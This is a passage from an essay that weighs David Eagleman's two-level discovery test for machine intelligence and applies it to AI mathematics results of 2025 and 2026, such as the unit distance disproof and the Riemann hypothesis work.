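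The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related point, in the comments under the Daily Nous post, that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test. People would call those who filled in the table intelligent, but not the table itself.

A discovery test withstands the look-up table objection better than a conversation test does, because nobody can fill in a table with a theory that nobody has thought of. If a machine produces a theory that is new and correct, the work of finding it must have happened somewhere in the machine, barring extraordinary luck. Searle's objection still applies, because the man in his thought experiment could in principle work out something new by following his program, still without understanding a word.

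Eagleman's best answer is probably that he is testing for intelligence, not for understanding in Searle's sense. *The Einstein Test* takes roughly this line, arguing that if a machine came up with special relativity on its own, we could hardly deny that it was capable of creative thought without also doubting what we find special about our own. This doesn't refute Searle, but anyone who used his argument to deny that the machine understood relativity would have to doubt that Einstein did too, since we have no better evidence about Einstein.

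Maudlin would disagree with that last step. He thinks we have a lot of other evidence about Einstein, starting with the fact that he had a human brain. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to identify real fruit, unless you know that people have been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. Similarly, he argues, knowing how a machine came to exist is a proper reason to demand more from it than from a person. This helps Eagleman, who also cares how a result came about, but it means that judges of his test would have to examine the machine as well as the discovery.

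Eagleman has not been consistent about whether it matters how a machine reaches its result. On The Diary Of A CEO, he described his self-driving car correctly stopping in complicated traffic. He said it didn't matter that the car may have made the decision quite differently from how he would have, because the decision was the same. If this also applies to theories, his two levels differ little.

### Einstein and Darwin had sources too

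The most awkward objection comes from Eagleman's own work on creativity. *The Runaway Species*, his book with the composer Anthony Brandt, argues that people create by "bending, breaking and blending" what they have already absorbed. A year after proposing the test, Eagleman discussed this idea with Brandt in *What do brains teach us about whether AI is creative?* (2024). Bending means altering a copy, as when a jazz player reworks a standard. An example of breaking is the division of a city into small areas, each with a phone tower, by engineers at Bell Labs, which led to cell phones. A mermaid is an example of blending. Eagleman said that every idea "has a genealogy". IBM had shown a phone with a touch screen in 1993, before Apple introduced the iPhone, which a reporter called the "Jesus phone" as if it had come from nowhere.

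Einstein's and Darwin's Level 2 discoveries may really be very good Level 1 discoveries, because they also combined existing ideas. Before Einstein's 1905 paper, Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations for how time and length change with motion, and Henri Poincaré had questioned whether two distant events are ever simply simultaneous. Darwin got a crucial idea from Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Alfred Russel Wallace had read the same essay and arrived at natural selection independently, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available to anyone who could combine them.

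A decent reply to this is that Lorentz and Einstein had nearly the same pieces but differed in their framework. Lorentz had the equations but treated the altered time as a mathematical device and kept the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. Einstein took the altered time to be time itself and had no use for the ether.

Eagleman argues similarly in the 2024 episode. He grants that AI bends, breaks and blends very well, and suggests thinking of its "hallucinations" (confident false statements) as hypotheses. But he says it cannot take a what-if seriously, work out what would follow, and judge the result. Brandt gives the example of Einstein, who accepted that light has the same speed for every observer and kept working out the consequences even when they went against common sense.

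This account of Level 2 is better than the original. It no longer requires ideas that come from nowhere, and judges can check whether the machine worked through its idea and rejected the versions that failed. But it makes the difference between the levels closer to one of degree than of kind, and there is no obvious reason why a machine that proposes ideas could not also learn to check them.

Other attempts to define a top level have the same problem. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of AI systems that do research, reserves its fourth and highest level for a "Generative Architect". Systems below that level look for the best discovery within a fixed framework, while a system at the top level searches the space of possible frameworks, including methods and tools as well as conceptual models. The survey suggests a "Nobel-Turing Test" as a benchmark, which a system would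 pass by making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. These criteria are close to Eagleman's, but the survey also puts at this level the finding of hidden connections between distant fields, if they lead to unifying principles. Eagleman would class finding hidden connections, as Swanson did with fish oil, as Level 1.

### Luck and brute force

A discovery may also be poor evidence about the mind of whoever made it. In 1928 mold got into one of Alexander Fleming's culture dishes and killed the bacteria around it, which led to penicillin. Other scientists have found things by trying every candidate on a long list. Credit is often hard to assign even among people. Gopnik pointed out to Eagleman that others confirmed Einstein's theory by measuring eclipses. A 2026 episode listed on Eagleman's *Podcast* page discusses who should get the credit when an AI supplies the crucial connection for an idea.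 These problems would apply equally to Zhang's proposal of a new law of nature.

The part of the objection about luck is easier to answer. Fleming observed the mold by accident, but someone still had to work out what it meant. People rarely arrive at a whole framework by accident, and luck would not explain a machine that kept producing frameworks in different fields.

Brute-force search is a harder case for the test. A program could write down millions of possible laws, check each against the data and keep the one that fits. It would then have proposed a model and compared it with the evidence, which is more or less how Eagleman describes Level 2. Darwin's theory strengthens the objection, because it explains how variation and selection produced the eye without anyone understanding optics. Generating and filtering can therefore get remarkable results without intelligence. Eagleman could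 reply that there are far too many possible frameworks to search blindly, and that knowing where to look is the intelligent part. That seems right, but judges would then need to know how many failures came before the success.

### Rediscovery as a usable procedure

Rediscovery tests are a more practical version of Eagleman's test because they use past discoveries. Judges don't have to wait for a machine to overturn physics, and they already know the right answer and roughly how hard it was to find.

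*The Einstein Test* proposes treating history's greatest "creative and disruptive insights" as a labelled dataset, meaning a set of problems with known answers. It sticks to physics and mathematics because a judge can prove or verify results in those fields. If a machine reaches the same idea by another route or in other notation, its version should also be formally equivalent to the original. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes Darwin, one of Eagleman's two main examples.

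The obvious difficulty is that any current LLM has read about relativity many times over. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist*, gets around this by withholding human knowledge that might give away the answer. The machine gets an interactive library or a dataset for each problem and has to do the rest. There are seven problems:

- inferring from observations of the sky that the planets go around the Sun
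- finding the laws of motion in a simulated world
- deriving the equation for a vibrating string
- inferring Maxwell's equations from simulations of electricity and magnetism
- inventing numerical methods for solving differential equations
- inventing Huffman coding, a way to compress data
- inventing efficient sorting algorithms

Yin would count success on a majority of these tests as significant progress towards an AI scientist, which is a more modest claim than Eagleman's. One large advantage of the design for Eagleman's purposes is that the machine has no literature to search. It can't pass by combining published facts, so a Level 1 discovery can't be mistaken for Level 2.

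The test also has weaknesses. The last three problems require a good method for a set task, not a new model of the world, so a system could reach a majority with those three and a single piece of physics. Whoever prepares the dataset also decides which observations matter, which was a large part of the original discovery. Atom2Vec had the same kind of help when it rebuilt columns of the periodic table.

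Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a version that would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911 and test whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In an interview with James Manyika (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields, with AI finding the crossovers. But he also admires scientists such as Einstein and Newton for leaps that look, in retrospect, as if they came out of the blue.

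By the 1911 cut-off, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also calculated that the Sun should bend starlight, though his figure was half the correct amount. The mathematics he still needed, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, had been in print for decades, but physicists weren't reading it, and Einstein learned of it from a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. Part of the machine's task would therefore be to find the right work in another field, which is Level 1. An earlier cut-off would make a purer test of Level 2 but leave the machine with even less to read.

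Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words today's models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. If it succeeded, the people running the test would need to check its training text for leaks of later knowledge, such as a modern preface in a scanned old book. They also know the answer and could unintentionally steer the model towards it. If the model proposes a thousand theories and a physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has done the filtering that Eagleman thinks machines are bad at.

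Researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a narrower question, whether a machine that predicts well has found the law behind its predictions. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and searched for the formula that best matched these predictions.

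Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The resulting formula looked nothing like this and made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that worked for its training task but didn't carry over to new tasks.

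The result shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence of a Level 2 discovery. It does not show that machines can't find a law, because the model had learned only to predict the next position and nobody had asked it to look for one. The result also bears on whether forming theories is fundamentally different from compressing data, a question that *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* leaves open. For this model, at least, learning to predict the orbits was not enough to find Newton's law.

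## AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 judged by the two levels

In June 2025 the think tank RAND published *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a commentary that judged AI by a standard much like Eagleman's. It accepted that systems such as AlphaFold had made huge breakthroughs, but considered these essentially feats of computation. It argued that more convincing evidence of understanding would be a new concept that makes people say "I get it now" when they hear it explained. The chemist August Kekulé had such an idea when his daydream of a snake eating its own tail led him to the ring structure of benzene. The commentary had found no LLM that had done anything similar.

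Two of the commentary's other predictions have held up well. One was that AI discoveries would probably come first in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. The other was that people would argue for years, with some experts calling a result groundbreaking and others calling it obvious.

One of the first big claims was wrong. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't even a Level 1 discovery, because each answer had already been published whole.

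### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's favorite problems, and this time the answer was new. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, simplify the proof and give their opinions of it.

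Erdős started from a square grid. The number 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, you get about eight unit distances per point. Larger numbers that can be written as such sums in more ways give more unit distances, and Erdős reached about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 for even the best arrangements, and most experts believed him. The model found arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

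Each grid point is a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. Prime numbers can produce such differences. For example, 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1. In larger number systems, called number fields, the same prime can break into more factors and so give more of these differences.

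The model limited the points to a region of fixed size and used larger and larger systems. The more obvious plan is to choose one larger system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this only gives Erdős's result again, whichever system you choose, and that calculation gives no reason to expect that changing the system would help.

In these systems each number has *f* coordinates, and *f* grows with the system. The region contains at most *Aᶠ* points for some constant *A*. Each factor of a suitable prime has a mirror-image partner, and the number of ways to choose between partners multiplies as *f* grows. With enough of these choices, at least *Bᶠ*/2 pairs of points differ by a number whose coordinates all have absolute value 1, where *B* is a constant larger than *A*. Keeping only one coordinate of each point gives points in the plane, and those pairs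 are still one unit apart. So *n* points have at least ½*n*^(log *B*/log *A*) unit distances, and the exponent doesn't shrink as *f* grows.

This works only if the points don't spread out too much and unique factorization doesn't fail too badly as the systems grow. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that infinite sequences of systems meeting these conditions exist. In the version that Alon and colleagues work out, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

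Most parts of the argument therefore already existed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce a single number of the required kind, and other researchers had used these sequences to design codes and pack spheres. The model's contribution was to apply systems of growing size to a problem in the plane. It produced the mathematics in one attempt, without human help. People then improved the writing and simplified the argument. Sawin, for instance, noticed that a single prime is enough.

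The nine mathematicians disagree about how original the construction was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom calls it a natural but far from trivial generalization of Erdős's grid. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found it in a similar amount of time if anyone had asked them to look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one himself. He had thought of letting the systems grow but found it "a very scary dynamic", and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

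Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Scientific American reports that several of the experts thought a proof would have been much richer mathematically.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, counting surprising hints more heavily. Three hints would help an expert reconstruct much of this proof: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem would need many more. His measure is speculative, as he says, but it suits this case better than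 Eagleman's levels because it allows for degrees of originality.

This is a Level 1 discovery, although a very difficult one, by the standard of Einstein and Darwin, but it should probably count as Level 2 by the standard of Eagleman's wristband experiment. Shankar points to the paragraph where the crucial idea appears in the model's reasoning, which begins "Suppose optimistically that". The model then worked out the consequences methodically, although Eagleman said in 2024 that AI could not take a what-if seriously and follow it through.

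### A counterexample before its explanation

A polynomial map sends each point in space to another by applying polynomials to its coordinates. The Jacobian conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

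The map fits in three lines and sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Finding it was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that a typical map of this size would have to satisfy 1,299 equations. The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, so a blind search would have been unlikely to succeed.

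Tao also gives an explanation that emerged afterwards. If you multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, you get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the one you started with, so you can't recover the original pair from the product alone. But if you already know roughly what the pair was, and the two polynomials share no root, you can tell which roots belong to which polynomial and, once their scale is fixed, recover both. The multiplication can therefore be reversed near a known pair, but not over the whole space of pairs. Tao then restricts this multiplication map to a three-dimensional slice that turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He admits that he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why this last step works.

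The idea about multiplication is close to what the RAND commentator wanted, because a person can understand it when it is explained. But it came after the map, and the finished formula doesn't show how Fable found it. If Fable was already using this idea when it found the formula, this is a good candidate for a small Level 2 discovery. If it reached the formula by clever calculation, the new way of seeing the problem came later.

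### Records for elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is much easier to classify. These curves have equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and the rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions where *x* and *y* are fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

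In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI had challenged AI to reach rank 30, hoping this would take "a useful new idea". In August 2026 Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Others have since reached 32.

No such idea seems to have been necessary. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique of searching for curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who has since found several other useful surfaces, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three known curves of rank at least 32, had half expected new records every week, which would have suggested that someone had a secret general method, but they didn't appear.

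This is Level 1 at most. It also shows that people who design discovery tests can misjudge which problems require a new idea, since Epoch AI chose one that seemed to and a large search solved it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. These zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it increased the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove obey it. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the people supervising it did little more than encourage it. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' ideas, which seems to place it at Level 1.

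In October OpenAI's models proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says only that the real parts of those zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that even this result would require them. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That description closely fits Level 1, yet Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics up to then, "by quite a margin". Eagleman was right that Level 1 would be enormously useful, but he probably didn't expect it to produce a result this important.

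Alpöge and Claude proved the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November. They released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. All of it passed his checks, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the parts that the main theorems depend on.

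People will need much longer to understand the proof. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, from a very early look, it seems to use the full power of several modern areas of number theory and geometry. Rubinstein's unfinished guide already runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps unproved. Romero (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

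Alpöge chose the general approach, which adapts an older argument about a simpler statement related to the hypothesis. By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end and made many suggestions that astonished him. We are more certain that the theorem is true than we are of most published proofs. The discovery could well be Level 2, but nobody can tell yet whether the proof contains a new framework.

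Tao's post describes a clearer case from the same week. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. They found an approximate solution by computer and then corrected it to an exact one. This was one of the approaches experts had expected to work, so the plan was not new, however difficult it was to carry out.

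### Whether mathematics counts

Eagleman's examples of Level 2 are about the physical world, and he expects scientists to compare their models with evidence, whereas mathematicians use proof. That difference seems a poor reason to exclude mathematics, since Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was already a new framework before Einstein needed it. But a machine can test a mathematical idea quickly and cheaply, while Eagleman's team had to build a wristband and drop people off a tower to test one of theirs.

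A better reason for caution is that these were mostly famous problems that people had already posed. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, says that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists". Many mathematicians instead spend their careers on long research programs, where much of the work is deciding what to ask. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

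People also supplied the question in a well-known biological case from 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain mobile pieces of DNA get into so many species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini models, came up with the same hypothesis in two days.

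Penadés's group had done the experiments but had not published the answer, so this was effectively a rediscovery test. But the group had already published that the DNA takes tails from viruses, and Penadés has said that all the pieces were in print separately. The co-scientist's hypothesis is about as clear a Level 1 result as Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, though it took far less human effort to find.

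Biologists can also rarely check an idea as quickly as mathematicians can. A proof either works or doesn't, so a model can tell when to keep trying, as Claude did through 650 failed ideas about the zeta function. The same models may therefore do less well than their proofs suggest in sciences where checking an idea is slow or a matter of judgment.

### Whether anyone can check that an idea is new

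Deciding which level a discovery belongs to also depends on knowing what was in the model's training data. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that outsiders usually can't know this because companies keep that data private. Companies also rarely publish the full conversations behind a discovery, so readers can't tell how much the user contributed. Failed attempts mostly go unreported, which makes the successes look more impressive. And since companies keep updating their models, even the original team may not be able to repeat the experiment.

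Mossel wants companies to release the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model itself and a complete record of the conversations. He thinks a discovery attributed to an AI system isn't scientifically valid without these. This standard is too strict for mathematics, where a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it. It is much more reasonable for claims about how a machine reasons, which are the subject of Eagleman's test.

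His argument applies fully to the false alarm over GPT-5. It is weaker against the later proofs as a whole, because the training data very likely didn't contain an unnoticed solution to the unit distance problem or the Riemann hypothesis, but it does apply to the ideas inside them. Wood complains that the model's unit distance paper failed to cite closely related work. We would assume that a human author who left out that work didn't know about it, but ChatGPT is in some sense "familiar" with all of it.

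Wood also points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. We at least have the figure of 650 failed ideas for the August work on the zeta function, and Li's estimate for the elliptic curves. With the Riemann hypothesis, the larger uncertainty is how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, and a full record of their conversations would help. Searchable training data would help less than it seems because, as Mossel admits, a search could easily miss an idea that appears there in another language or in quite different terms.
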